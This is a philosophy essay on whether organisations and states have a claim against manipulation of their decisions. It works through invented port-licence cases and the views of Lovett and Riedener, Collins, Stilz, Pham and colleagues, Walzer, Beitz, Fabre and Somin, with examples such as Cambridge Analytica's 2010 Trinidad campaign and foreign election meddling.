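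McMahon (1995), in *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations*, holds that only individual humans can have rights and duties, and that this would be so even if the best theory in social science treated organisations as persons. He also assumes that anything properly regarded as an agent has a good of its own. He could therefore accept that a takeover is bad for the ministry but deny that it wrongs the ministry. Schwartzman and Walt (2017), in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, agree that being an agent does not settle what an organisation is entitled to, but leave open whether the right moral theory will give corporations rights. If they are right, List and Pettit's arguments about voting procedures cannot show that anyone owes the ministry anything.

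Individualists can explain part of what is wrong in the port cases. The harbour master in Better Port lied to three civil servants, although the dockworkers' safety may justify the lie. The consultant in Same Result told a similar lie and also risked the dockworkers' safety, since he didn't know that the panel would have chosen the firm anyway. But a lie to three officials seems a small part of what is wrong with a firm secretly controlling a public decision.

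Bought Chair is harder for individualists, because nobody lies to the members. The lease may turn out no worse for the public than the alternatives. Each option is one member's favourite, another's second choice and the third's last, so the lease disappoints the members no more than any other result would. If something is still wrong, an individualist has to add to her list of interests. She might say that people have an interest in acting together successfully, or in making their own institutions.

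### An interest in acting well together

Lovett and Riedener start from a puzzle about what we owe organisations. If you promise Oxford University that you will set up a graduate programme, you seem to owe it the programme, and if an orphanage gave you a good childhood, you seem to owe it some gratitude. But Goldman Sachs has no claim to a vote, and a court that broke up Standard Oil for abusing its monopoly would not be doing anything like killing a person.

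Lovett and Riedener give three reasons to reject the simplest explanation, that we really owe these things to the organisation's members. The people who ran the orphanage when you were a child may all have left, yet you still seem to owe the orphanage something. They may have done no more than their jobs required, which would not normally create a debt of gratitude. And you can't settle the debt by sending the staff flowers.

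We also can't explain all of organisations' claims by their own features. If organisations had claims because they are rational agents, Goldman Sachs should have a claim to vote. If only beings with welfare had claims, and organisations have no welfare because they are not conscious, nobody would owe Oxford or the orphanage anything.

Lovett and Riedener's solution is that individuals have an interest in taking part in successful group agency. People want to do things well and to do them with others. Group agency is also especially impressive because groups can do things no individual could, such as care for thousands of orphans over a century. A person takes part by helping to make the group's decisions or carry them out, but she benefits only if she does so willingly, so an enslaved cook gains nothing from a restaurant's success. If you break your promise to Oxford, you make it harder for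 the university to act successfully, which sets back the interests of its current members. You therefore have to treat the university in some respects as if it had a claim on you, even though it has none.

This account comes close to a claim against manipulation. Lovett and Riedener say it would be wrong to mislead Nike about the size of the market for trainers in Suriname, because lying to a company impairs its ability to act successfully. But they give the same reason for not stealing Nike's shoes. They object to damaging the company's agency by any means, so it is unclear what they should say about a deception that helps the company.

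In Better Port, the forged figures helped the ministry run a safer port, which was presumably one of its aims. Arguably the success wasn't the ministry's own, because the harbour master had chosen the firm. But the officials still voted on, signed and carried out the lease, and Lovett and Riedener do not say how much outside steering is compatible with taking part. On the interest theory, the officials have a claim against the harbour master only if their interest in an honest decision greatly outweighs the dockworkers' interest in not getting hurt, which seems unlikely. The theory therefore implies that he may have wronged nobody, whereas many people would say that he wronged the panel for a good reason.

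In Same Result, the ministry does as well as it would have with honest papers. Lovett and Riedener could say that a ministry can't act successfully for long if it can't rely on its briefings, but this concerns later decisions more than the decision about the port. Their account works best for Bought Chair, where the members willingly took part in a joint decision and the firm made their votes nearly pointless.

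Their account also depends on what sort of state the ministry belongs to. Citizens of a democracy vote, petition and protest, so they take part in what their state does and can have a claim against people who undermine it. Lovett and Riedener think that most subjects of an autocracy take no real part in its decisions, and carry them out unwillingly if at all. The autocracy's officials do take part, but their interest is illegitimate because the regime denies their fellow citizens self-determination. Deceiving an autocracy's transport ministry would therefore not violate any claim of this kind, though it might wrong people in other ways.

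### Can a group have rights of its own?

Basing rights on autonomy, as Kantians do, would be the most direct way to support a claim against manipulation. If persons have rights because they can govern themselves, and organisations can govern themselves too, then taking over an organisation's decisions violates its rights whatever the result. All three port cases would be wrong for this reason. Collins notes that groups seem capable of autonomy on the standard accounts of group agency, but that philosophers have tended to treat this as a reason to reject the Kantian view. Lovett and Riedener's puzzle may explain why, since the same argument seems to imply that Goldman Sachs has a right to vote.

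Collins accepts for the sake of argument that only sentient beings have fundamental rights, and argues that groups qualify in a limited way. Her argument starts from blame. List and Pettit say that an agent is fit to be blamed if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. Collins replies that a complex machine could meet these conditions, but blaming it would make no sense because it couldn't suffer or feel remorse. Blame is partly meant to make its target feel remorse, and forgiveness depends on remorse too. So if groups can be blameworthy, as most writers on group agency think, they must be able to feel that they have done wrong.

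Collins thinks groups can feel things through their members. A group feels that it has done wrong when a member feels this on its behalf. The feeling must fall within the member's role, arise because of that role, and occur while she is performing it and seeing things from the group's point of view. Collins extends this to other emotions. If her university drops in the rankings, she might not care as a private person, but the university's culture may require staff to care, and she may feel humiliated as a member of staff. She says the humiliation is then the university's, although she is the one who feels it. Hunger usually doesn't transfer, because few jobs require anyone to be hungry.

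If such emotions can ground rights, the group itself holds some of these rights, and its own experience at least partly justifies them. Collins's example is a group's right not to have others gratuitously cause it painful emotions. She does not think this gives groups dignity or political rights such as voting, and she suspects that individuals' rights may always take priority.

Collins doesn't derive a claim against manipulation, and it would be difficult to derive one from her argument. In Same Result, nobody at the ministry discovers what the consultant did, so no official feels anything about it on the ministry's behalf. In Bought Chair, the members know what is happening and may well feel humiliated as members of the panel. A right based on felt emotions would therefore protect the ministry better from open contempt than from a secret takeover. If secret mockery wrongs a person who never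 hears of it, as one could argue, then the wrong doesn't depend on what she feels.

A few philosophers think that a group might be conscious in its own right. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. List replied that such groups do not integrate information in the way that consciousness requires, and Collins also denies that any realistic group is conscious. Even if Schwitzgebel were right, it would not follow that the United States would experience an undetected takeover as bad.

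### Citizens as makers of their institutions

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, asks why colonised peoples were entitled to independence. One answer is that colonial powers governed them unjustly, often atrociously. Reformers tried to make colonial rule more humane, and in 1919 the League of Nations set up a system of mandates that was supposed to ensure that some territories were governed in their inhabitants' interests. Stilz believes that most people would still object to colonial rule even if it had protected everyone's basic rights. She describes citizens as both "takers", who benefit from their institutions, and "makers", who have an interest in creating them together.

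A right to vote does not by itself satisfy this interest, because it need not give people a say in whom they share a state with. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same voting rights as a French citizen. She thinks the Libyans would still have had a claim to their own state. In similar real cases, Ireland elected members to the British parliament for more than a century before independence, and France gave Algerian adults full citizenship in the 1950s.

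Stilz concludes that self-determination is valuable because it lets people affirm the institutions they sustain together. This requires a state that protects basic rights and has the willing support of most of its citizens for their political cooperation. Not everyone cares about affirming their institutions. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government to his relationship with a life insurance company, and someone with that attitude would lose little if an equally just foreign power took over. But citizens who value their joint project would lose something that even good foreign rule could not replace.

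The political philosopher David Miller objects that theories like this risk becoming either nationalist, if a shared culture defines the people, or voluntarist, if a regime's authority depends on whether its subjects happen to affirm it. Stilz answers the first worry by saying that people become a people through political cooperation, so multinational states such as Belgium and India can qualify. She answers the second by requiring only that most citizens affirm the state, and by arguing that everyone has a duty to support some reasonably just state. The objection is most serious when a group wants to redraw a border, and less so when somebody seizes control of an existing ministry, because nobody then disputes whose ministry it is.

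Better Port resembles benevolent colonialism on a very small scale. The citizens get a better port but lose some control over how their institutions choose it. In an example that helps with Same Result, Stilz says she would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's collective choice of a new colleague, even if the dean imposed the candidate she herself had preferred. The cases differ because the consultant got the panel to do what it would have done anyway, but in both the objection doesn't depend on disliking the outcome.

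However, Stilz is mainly interested in whether citizens can affirm their political association as a whole, and one rigged licence would hardly stop them. She mentions manipulation only to say that people's endorsement of their state has no moral weight if it results from fear or indoctrination. This leaves a problem with secret takeovers. Suppose that a foreign government secretly controls every ministry but leaves citizens free to speak, vote and organise. They still affirm the state because they believe they run it. Nobody has frightened or indoctrinated them, and their basic rights are safe, yet it would be strange to call the state's actions theirs. The best reply is probably that they have affirmed an arrangement that does not exist.

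In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl have a stricter idea of authorship that deals with this case more easily. They hold that citizens are joint authors of a policy when it expresses their joint intentions, which means that their intentions must help cause the policy as well as match it. They imagine a reliable deity who creates an algorithm that turns facts about society into perfectly just laws. Replacing a legislature with this algorithm might be a great improvement, but they think something valuable would be lost because citizens would no longer author their laws.

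In Same Result, however, the panel's votes did cause the licence to be granted, so we need another of Lovett and Zuehl's points to explain what went wrong. They argue that autonomous choice requires some knowledge and rationality, so ignorant voters get less of the value of self-government. A panel that decides on doctored papers is in a similar position. It has helped to author the decision, but less fully than if it had known about the accidents and accepted the risk.

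Niko Kolodny offers a rival explanation of democracy's value, based only on equality. As Lovett and Zuehl describe his view, unequal political power creates an objectionable hierarchy, somewhat like a caste system. This seems to explain all three port cases. The harbour master, the consultant and the firm each got more power over a public decision than other citizens had, regardless of how they used it. Lovett and Zuehl reply that their algorithm would leave everyone equally powerless, so the loss it causes can't be a loss of equality. But this reply doesn't help explain hijacking, because a hijacking always involves a hijacker with too much power. Authorship may also matter, but we can condemn all three takeovers without appealing to it.

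### Manipulating a population without targeting anyone

The victims in the port story are easy to find, but Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, consider campaigns that affect a whole population while barely affecting any one person. They extend Klenk's account from individuals to groups. On the extended account, someone aims to manipulate a group when he tries to get it to do something without caring whether his tactic reveals any reason for the group to do it.

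They call such manipulation "emergent" if it has three further features. First, it can't be reduced to manipulating individuals. Second, it doesn't matter which individuals respond, since many different combinations of them would produce the same result. Third, it works through powers that only groups have, such as the power to mobilise a movement.

They distinguish two forms of manipulation, which can occur together. Stochastic manipulation reaches many people in the expectation that a few will change their behaviour, which is enough for it to succeed. Fragmented manipulation reaches people through local sources they trust, so that a centrally planned campaign looks like a genuine movement.

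Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. Indo-Caribbean voters there tend to support the United National Congress, and Afro-Caribbean voters the People's National Movement. Percy Villafana, a pensioner, had crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property during a walkabout. His gesture became the emblem of a protest movement called "Do So!", which spread on Facebook. The political consultants later known as Cambridge Analytica then promoted the movement with graffiti that seemed to be the work of young people.

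Alexander Nix, who became the firm's chief executive, explained the plan in a recorded sales presentation. The campaign was meant to make young Indo-Caribbeans and Afro-Caribbeans apathetic about voting. He expected the Indo-Caribbeans to vote anyway because their parents would tell them to, while the Afro-Caribbeans would stay at home. He claimed this produced a turnout difference of about 40% among people aged 18 to 35 and swung a very close election by about 6%.

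Those figures are Nix's claims about a product he was selling. Pham and colleagues mention his reputation for exaggeration and say it is unclear whether tactics like these work at all. Ted Cruz's presidential campaign credited its data-driven methods, including psychological profiling, with its 2016 victory in Iowa, then stopped using the profiling after it lost South Carolina. Some psychologists report evidence that targeted messages can persuade people, but that doesn't show what happened in Trinidad. The coalition led by the United National Congress won 29 of the 41 seats, so the election was not very close overall, although a 6% swing could have decided some seats. Nix later said that the campaign aimed to protest against corruption and that his firm had never suppressed votes. The movement existed before the consultants became involved, but how much they added to it is unknown.

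Pham and colleagues argue that such a campaign can be wrong even if it undermines nobody's autonomy. A young man who stayed at home might later endorse his choice, since politicians may well have been corrupt. But Pham and colleagues think young voters as a group could not endorse having abstained, because the campaign disregarded and damaged the group's interest in voting. The election would then fail to reflect the democratic will, making the resulting government less legitimate.

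They support the idea that a group can be alienated from its own decision with a story about an assembly. Every member wants to build a clinic and would do her share. But vague rumours about free-riders lead each member to doubt that the others will do theirs, so each reasonably votes against the clinic, and the assembly rejects a plan that everyone supports. Each member is rational and well informed about everything except the others' intentions. The group lacks trust, and whoever spread the rumours could have destroyed that trust without seriously affecting any one person's autonomy.

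This also explains why Pham and colleagues are interested in the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind much of the social media campaign of 2016. About 126 million people saw its material on Facebook, and very few of them can have lost much autonomy as a result. But the agency ran pages for opposing sides, such as "Blacktivist" and "Secured Borders", and spread false stories that could reduce trust in news organisations. Pham and colleagues argue that governments need trustworthy institutions to find out what they ought to do and to justify it in public.

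Pham and colleagues come closest of these authors to objecting to the manipulation of a group as such. They say that legitimacy requires a citizenry that is "holistically unmanipulated". But their examples don't show that manipulation can affect a group without affecting individuals. People who took the Do So! graffiti for the work of local teenagers were mistaken about who was addressing them, even if the mistake was minor. And a wrong can have individual victims whom nobody can identify. If a factory's smoke slightly raises the cancer risk of a city's million residents, it will kill some of them, and our inability to say which ones doesn't make the city the real victim. Emergent manipulation may be irreducible in Collins's sense, since no list of manipulated voters captures it, while the reasons for objecting to it still concern individual citizens.

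It is also unclear which group the campaign manipulated. Young voters have no procedure for reaching a common view, so they are not a group agent on List and Pettit's account. The whole electorate is more plausibly a group agent, because it chooses a parliament under fixed rules. Pham and colleagues leave open whether such a group has moral standing of its own or whether, as Lovett and Riedener say of organisations, we only have to act as if it did.

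Their argument is less useful if a campaign has no effect on voting. Do So! could still count as attempted manipulation, since their definition depends on what the manipulator aims at and disregards, but it could not then have stopped the election from reflecting the democratic will. It might still have reduced trust, perhaps mainly because it was exposed. Politicians from the People's National Movement questioned the election's legitimacy after a documentary about Cambridge Analytica appeared in 2019.

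### Does a separate group harm count the same loss twice?

Several of these positions could be true at once, and someone who accepts more than one may count the same loss twice under different names. The table shows what is wrong in the port cases according to each position.

| | Better Port | Same Result | Bought Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' interests only, narrowly understood | A lie to the officials, perhaps justified | A lie to the officials and a risk to dockworkers | Any bad results for the public |
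| Lovett and Riedener | Perhaps nothing, since the ministry succeeds and dockworkers benefit | Little, unless the ministry can no longer rely on its papers | Members lose their part in a joint decision |
| Collins | Nothing while the forgery stays secret | Nothing while the deception stays secret | The ministry's humiliation, which its members feel |
| Stilz | Citizens lose some control as makers, though they gain as takers | Citizens lose some control, though the result is the same | Citizens lose some control to the firm |

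If we say that the firm in Bought Chair deprived the officials and citizens of their share in a joint decision, and then add that it deprived the ministry of control over the same decision, we seem to be counting one loss twice. It would be like valuing a club's stolen minibus at £20,000 and then adding £20,000 for the members' shares in it. Similarly, in English company law, when a wrongdoer damages a company and its shares lose value, the shareholders generally can't claim for the fall if it merely reflects the company's loss, because the company's own claim already covers that loss.

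The objection has much less force against separate claims than against separate harms. Counting a harm twice exaggerates the damage, but recognizing a second claim doesn't, because claims don't add up in the same way. Someone who steals a painting on loan to a museum wrongs both the owner and the museum, although only one painting is missing. The firm could likewise wrong both the ministry and its officials without doing twice the damage.

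Lovett and Riedener avoid the problem because they think only members have claims, and Stilz avoids it because the interests she describes belong to citizens. Collins has to answer it. She compares a group's feelings to its speech. When a spokeswoman makes a statement for a university, only her mouth moves, and when she is humiliated on its behalf, only she has the feeling. Collins argues that humiliation also includes beliefs and concerns about things like rankings. In her example these come from the university, so the whole emotion, and any right based on it, belongs to the university even though the spokeswoman is the one who feels it.

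This reply avoids counting the feeling twice, but only by denying that the spokeswoman has a claim as a private person. That seems wrong if the humiliation spoils her week. Collins can say that the spokeswoman may also feel a private humiliation, which gives her a separate claim. But if humiliation is bad mostly because of how it feels, it is hard to see why a feeling should give the university a claim of its own just because the person who has it is at work.

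We can test whether a group's loss matters independently by imagining a group in which nobody has a stake. Suppose a committee meets once a year only because a bequest pays for its lunch. Its decisions affect nobody, its members don't care what it decides or who controls it, and it answers to no wider public. It has a proper voting procedure and a consistent set of views, so List and Pettit would presumably call it an agent. If somebody secretly rigs its votes, anyone who bases rights on autonomy alone has to say that he wrongs the committee. Most people would probably find it hard to see a victim, but would change their minds if the committee ran a port, because its decisions would then affect others.

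## Is control of its own decisions a basic interest of a state?

Unlike the lunch committee's decisions, a state's decisions affect millions of people, so someone usually has reason to object when an outsider takes control of those decisions. This does not show that every state has a basic interest in controlling its own decisions, partly because "basic" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "basic"

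An interest might be basic because every state has it, because a state's other interests depend on it, or because it is weighty enough to override other interests. None of these implies the others. Almost every state would like to borrow more cheaply, but states that borrow at high rates still run schools and armies. A government can do almost nothing without electricity, yet it might sensibly accept an hour's power cut to save a modest sum. Tuvalu's islands lie barely above the sea, so its interest in stopping sea-level rise outweighs nearly every other, but landlocked Bolivia has no coast to protect.

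Even if everything a state does depends on controlling its decisions, this interest doesn't necessarily outweigh its others. Losing all control could be disastrous for a state, but losing control over the decision on one port licence might matter less than a bad harvest. Defining a basic interest as one that an agent has whatever its aims doesn't settle how much that interest matters.

### Lists of state interests

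In 1980 the political scientists Alexander George and Robert Keohane named three interests that states share: physical survival, autonomy and economic well-being. Alexander Wendt, in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), added collective self-esteem, a group's need to feel good about itself. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls made a different kind of list, for what he called liberal peoples.

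| | Whose interests | The interests |
|---|---|---|
| George and Keohane | States | Survival, autonomy, economic well-being |
| Wendt | States together with their societies | The same three, and collective self-esteem |
| Rawls | Liberal peoples | Political independence, a free culture with civil liberties, security, territory |

Wendt mostly argues that states acquire their interests through dealings with one another, but he thinks these four come with being a state. He calls them objective because a state has them whether or not its leaders know it. Leaders have to work out what the interests require, and Wendt thinks a state whose leaders keep getting this wrong will eventually die out. A hijacker who controls a cabinet's briefings can therefore take away the state's autonomy and also make the cabinet misjudge what the state's survival or prosperity requires.

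Wendt defines autonomy as the ability of a state and its society to control how they allocate resources and choose their government. Without it, he says, they would struggle to meet demands at home or respond to events abroad. But he says autonomy comes in degrees, and a state can trade some of it away when dependence brings enough benefits. So he thinks all states have an interest in autonomy, and their other interests partly depend on it, but it does not always override them.

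States probably don't die out without autonomy. Mongolia's leaders took direction from Moscow for most of the time from the 1920s to the 1980s, and Mongolia outlived the Soviet Union. Wendt could reply that a state needs liberty, and not just survival, to preserve its identity as a state. But that reply makes liberty part of the state's identity, so it doesn't explain why the state needs liberty to preserve that identity.

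Rawls's list is narrower because he distinguishes peoples from states. A people, in his sense, has a reasonably just constitutional government that serves its basic interests. In a passage Tan quotes, Rawls says the difference between a people and a state is "enormous" if the state's interests include enlarging its empire or converting other societies to its religion. Rawls therefore doesn't claim that every government has an interest in independence that others should respect.

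All three lists include some form of independence, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wendt took three of his four interests from George and Keohane, and Rawls was asking which interests could support fair rules between peoples, not what every state needs. The lists also don't mention manipulation, which can leave a state's United Nations seat, army and borders intact, for example when a foreign intelligence service writes its cabinet papers.

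### The precondition argument

To get from autonomy in general to freedom from manipulation, one can argue as follows.

1. Every state has aims of some kind.
2. A state can pursue its aims only by making decisions and carrying them out.
3. Manipulation redirects a state's decisions towards what the manipulator wants.
4. A state has an interest in preventing whatever interferes with the pursuit of its aims.
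5. Therefore every state has an interest in preventing manipulation, whatever its aims are.

The account of states as group agents implies that every state has aims. Somalia had no working central government for much of the 1990s, so it may not have had aims in this sense, but it also had no central decisions for anyone to manipulate.

A state must control its decisions to pursue an aim, but it doesn't need that control for benefits it gets without pursuing them. For example, mountains may keep out invaders, or a powerful neighbour may patrol the sea for its own reasons.

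The third premise depends on Raz's point that manipulation distorts how an agent decides, because honest evidence also changes decisions. If the neighbouring state sends the transport ministry accurate accident figures in the hope of stopping the licence, it may succeed without manipulating anyone.

The argument's main weakness is its inference that redirecting a state's decisions interferes with its aims. A manipulator can redirect a state from a bad plan to a good one, as the harbour master did when his forged figures led the panel to choose a safer firm. An appeal to risk can repair the argument. A manipulator's purposes may diverge from the state's at any time, so his ability to redirect its decisions puts all its aims at risk.

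This version seems sound. It applies to peaceful and aggressive states, and to tyrannies as well as democracies, since a dictator also needs accurate reports from his generals. However, it makes control valuable only for its results. It also implies that states have an equally basic interest in electricity and literate officials, so it cannot show that manipulating a state is a special kind of wrong.

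### The benevolent guardian

Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly selects the facts that reach a small state's cabinet. The service has exactly the same goals as the state, is better than the cabinet at achieving them, and leaves out whatever would lead the ministers to a mistake. The border is quiet, the hospitals improve and the treasury grows. All the state's other interests are better served than they would be if the ministers read everything.

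Under the precondition argument, this state has no grounds for complaint. Defenders of the argument can reply that no real guardian is so reliable, and that a state that cannot see or dismiss its guardian takes a great risk even if the guardian has behaved well so far. This is a good reason for real states to refuse guardians. But if we stipulate that this guardian will never change its aims or make worse decisions than the cabinet, the risk disappears, and many people will still think the state has lost something.

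Perhaps, for lack of practice, the ministers would lose the ability to govern. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that peoples have to win freedom for themselves because only then do they develop the virtues needed to keep it. Charles Beitz points out in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979, revised 1999) that this is an empirical claim, which Mill based on the experience of European states. Even if it is true, it matters less to a state whose guardian will never leave. The ministers would also still get some practice, since they debate and vote every week, although they never learn to cope with bad news.

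Another reply is that the guardian doesn't serve all of the state's aims, because the state also wants to decide for itself. That is true of many states, but it makes the interest depend on what a state happens to want, and some states care less about control than others. Ecuador adopted the US dollar in 2000 during a banking crisis, which left American officials setting interest rates that affect its economy without trying to serve it. Yet nobody hijacked Ecuador's monetary policy, because its own government gave it up openly and could in principle take it back. If every state has an interest in control, it is probably an interest in deciding which matters to leave to others, not in deciding every matter itself.

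Under the other half of the definition, an interest is basic if an agent couldn't be that agent without it. If the service determined every decision, the cabinet's procedure would no longer settle anything, and the only group agent left might be the service, with the cabinet unknowingly carrying out its decisions. A state that has an interest in continuing to exist therefore has an interest in avoiding a complete takeover. But an agent can survive much manipulation, as people do, so this argument doesn't cover the single rigged licence. It also isn't obvious that every state has an interest in continuing to exist, since Czechoslovakia's parliament voted in 1992 to dissolve the country.

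In *The Moral Standing of States*, Michael Walzer (1980) imagines a case similar to the guardian. Algeria's revolution has produced a brutal religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to the Algerians' water, would turn them all into Swedish-style social democrats. They would set up a free and equal society and feel no loss. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not use it, because the Algerians' religion and politics have value for the Algerians, even though they never chose them from a range of alternatives.

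But the Swedes would replace the Algerians' aims, while the guardian serves the aims the state already has. Walzer condemns the chemical because it destroys things the Algerians value. The guardian destroys nothing of that kind, so someone could reject the chemical and still accept the guardian.

To object to the guardian, we must also hold that it is good for a state's decisions to be its own, apart from how well they turn out. Stilz, like Lovett and Zuehl, locates this value, authorship, in citizens rather than in the state. With this premise, the argument counts against the guardian, but it no longer obviously applies to every state, because in some states the citizens have little part in deciding anything.

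### Which states have autonomy worth respecting?

The idea that all states have such autonomy comes from an analogy with persons. In 1749 the philosopher Christian Wolff described nations as free persons living in a state of nature, that is, without a common government. He reasoned that because nations are all equal, none may interfere in another's government.

Immanuel Kant also opposed interference in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), but he held that every state ought to have a republican constitution. Some commentators conclude that he would have allowed intervention to promote republics. Beitz thinks it more likely that Kant expected republics to emerge from struggles within each country. Mill made larger exceptions. He allowed outsiders to help a people fighting foreign rule, and he held that the rule against intervention did not protect nations he called "barbarous". The second exception allowed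 for governments like that of the East India Company, which ruled much of India and had employed Mill for decades.

Walzer protects far more states than Mill does, but for the sake of their people. In his view, governments are instruments of political communities, and individuals have a right to live in a historic community of their own under institutions they have worked out together. Foreigners know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge whether its government suits it, so they must presume a certain "fit" between the country and its government. A government can therefore be illegitimate to its own citizens, who are free to rebel, while foreigners must still treat it as legitimate.

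Walzer's example is the Nicaraguan revolution. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in the autumn of 1978 and won a second in the summer of 1979. In between, they negotiated a broader alliance and had to commit to the kind of regime they would set up. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut this bargaining short, and the new regime would have reflected the wishes of the army and whichever rebels it favoured.

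The presumption of fit has exceptions. Foreigners may help a nation fighting to secede, counter another state's intervention in a civil war, or stop massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. Stilz would trace the first exception to the interest that persistently alienated groups have in redrawing borders.

Walzer wrote mainly about armies, and he does not want to forbid all diplomatic and economic pressure. But he says his arguments also rule out any outside determination of a country's constitution, and the Swedish chemical case is a takeover without violence. Part of his case doesn't apply to secret takeovers. He treats people's willingness to resist an invader as evidence that they value their state, and says that an invasion nobody resists is a lesser crime or no crime. People can't resist a takeover they don't know about, so their failure to resist isn't evidence that they accept it.

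Beitz rejects the analogy between states and persons. He says that only people, alone or in groups, think or will, and that states as such do not. List and Pettit's work gives one reason to doubt this, but being able to form judgements doesn't entitle a group to respect. Beitz's more important objection is that hardly any government has the actual consent of the people it governs, so states can't claim respect on the ground that their citizens have freely associated to pursue common ends. Most people are born under their government and cannot easily leave. If foreign interference is wrong merely because it coerces people without their consent, ordinary government is wrong too.

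Beitz concludes that ordinary government differs from foreign coercion only if the state's institutions satisfy principles of justice that rational citizens would accept. In his words, "The autonomy of states is the outer face of their legitimacy." He would forbid any use of power, including bribing officials, that interferes with the normal decision-making procedures of a state that is just or likely to become just if left alone. He would allow outsiders to interfere with other states if doing so would promote justice, they have good information and safeguards against serving themselves, they respect other moral limits, and the drawbacks are not too great.

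Walzer objects that this resembles protecting individuals only when they have the right opinions or way of life. We don't deny foolish or unkind people control over their own lives. Beitz agrees, but says the principle that protects people is his reason for treating states differently. If every person deserves respect as a source of ends, a state that denies its members that respect can't demand it for itself.

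Beitz seems right that a dictatorship's ministry has no claim to honest treatment for its own sake. Walzer's argument is stronger as a warning about who would act on that conclusion than as an objection to it. Beitz himself says governments are seldom impartial when they claim to intervene for another people's good. Walzer also thinks, against Beitz, that people who never had a vote can have made their institutions their own through a long history of struggle and compromise. But a regime may fit its people because it has lied to them for decades, and under Walzer's presumption foreigners should respect that fit without asking how it came about.

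### Subverting an election to prevent a greater wrong

Even a democracy's interest in controlling its decisions may give way to other people's interests. Cécile Fabre (2018), in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion*, imagines that President Jones of Blue, who is standing for re-election, has ordered an unjust invasion of a neighbouring country. His opponent, Smith, would stop it. Fabre argues that the neighbour may run propaganda in Blue, make threats, finance Smith's campaign, and in principle even tamper with the vote.

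She argues that people have democratic rights only to the extent that using them makes people more likely to respect and promote everyone's human rights, including those of foreigners. Citizens who vote to authorise mass violations of human rights forfeit their democratic rights, much as an attacker forfeits the right not to be harmed in self-defence, so thwarting their votes does not wrong them.

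Not all of Jones's voters want the invasion, though. Some may have believed him when he promised peace, as many Americans believed Lyndon Johnson's assurances about Vietnam in 1964. Fabre replies that if they knew the truth, they would either abandon Jones, and so ought to welcome the subversion, or support him anyway and forfeit their rights. This reply overlooks that a misled voter could reasonably welcome a foreign broadcast that exposed Jones's lie and still object to a foreigner changing her vote.

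Others may support Jones only because he would help the poor at home. Fabre accepts that subversion may infringe these voters' rights, but argues that the neighbour may sometimes infringe them to prevent a much greater harm, just as people fighting a just war may sometimes harm innocent bystanders. She also considers a candidate who is bluffing about an unjust policy. If someone shoots at you, you have reason to shoot back, even if neither of you knows that the gun holds blanks. She thinks the same applies to voters who try to bring about the policy.

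Smith's voters have forfeited nothing either. They may be glad that the invasion ends, but a false count would also put the neighbour's chosen president in charge of Blue's schools, taxes and courts. Fabre would presumably say that this harm has to be proportionate to the harm prevented. Her historical example supports milder methods better than it supports tampering. In the 2000 Yugoslav presidential election, the United States helped the opponents of Slobodan Milošević, who was under indictment for crimes against humanity, with things like polling and campaign research. That help gave them a better chance of competing, whereas a false count would have made both sides' votes irrelevant.

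Fabre claims only that subversion can be justified if no stronger considerations count against it. She warns that hacking, disinformation and tampering might destroy trust in elections so thoroughly that targeted sanctions, or even a very quick war, would have been better. If she is right, others may sometimes violate a state's interest in controlling its own decisions, but only for a weighty reason.

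The weight of this interest also matters to how a victim state may respond. Elad Uzan's *Is Election Meddling an Act of War?* (2021) argues that meddling aims to replace a sovereign people's choice of leaders with a foreign power's, and that this may be a just cause for war. Britain lawfully fought for the Falkland Islands in 1982, in a war that killed nearly a thousand people, although Argentina's initial invasion had killed no British people. But even with a just cause, force must be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to succeed. Uzan argues that better security or sanctions would usually work at least as well, and that bombing the meddler would not restore voters' trust. He concludes that states can never ethically use force against election meddling. His argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion, since he says only that force is "probably" unnecessary in most cases.

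### Does it matter that the deceiver is foreign?

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Rights and Wrongs of Electoral Interference*, the law professor Ilya Somin argues that foreigners who deceive voters do nothing worse than citizens who deceive them. Russia's hacking and lying in 2016 were wrong, he says, but would have been equally wrong if Americans had done them for the same purpose. He adds that deception by domestic politicians affects American elections far more than deception by any foreign power. Talk of a state's interests, by contrast, suggests that the danger comes from abroad.

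Somin also thinks that some foreign influence is admirable. In his example, Ruritania is about to vote on introducing slavery, and neighbouring Freedonia pays for a publicity campaign that persuades Ruritanians to vote against it. He thinks even lying to the voters might be justified if nothing else could prevent slavery. In his view, that depends on how great the injustice is, how likely the lie is to prevent it, and whether a more honest method would work, not on whether the liar is Ruritanian.

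The blogger James Joyner replied that interference by a foreign state is arguably an act of war. Somin answered that the Russian operation was wrong and often illegal, but not equivalent to an armed attack. Joyner's comparison seems exaggerated, but there are better reasons to treat foreigners differently. A domestic politician who lies has to face the voters again and live under the government they elect. Courts and journalists can question her more easily than an officer in Moscow. Unlike a foreign government, she also has a right to take part honestly in the decision she corrupts, because she is a member of the group making it.

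These reasons support extra precautions against foreigners, but they don't show that a particular lie is worse for the person who believes it when a foreigner tells it, or that the group always loses more control to a foreigner. A president who deceives his own citizens about an election can stay in power for decades, while a foreign campaign may change no votes. If a state has an interest in controlling its decisions, that interest also covers manipulation from within the country, so it would apply to the firm that paid the transport ministry's consultant whether the firm was foreign or domestic.

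### What the interest permits

Rulers who call their critics foreign agents usually ignore people at home who hijack the state's decisions. In *Election Hacking and the Global Politics of Attention*, Julia Slupska notes that China defends its control of information by appealing to sovereignty, and that Russia has banned foreign organisations on the grounds that their ideas might undermine the state. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which both belong, has called information harmful to other states' "spiritual, moral and cultural spheres" a security threat. Democracies that want protection from foreign propaganda can end up making a similar claim.

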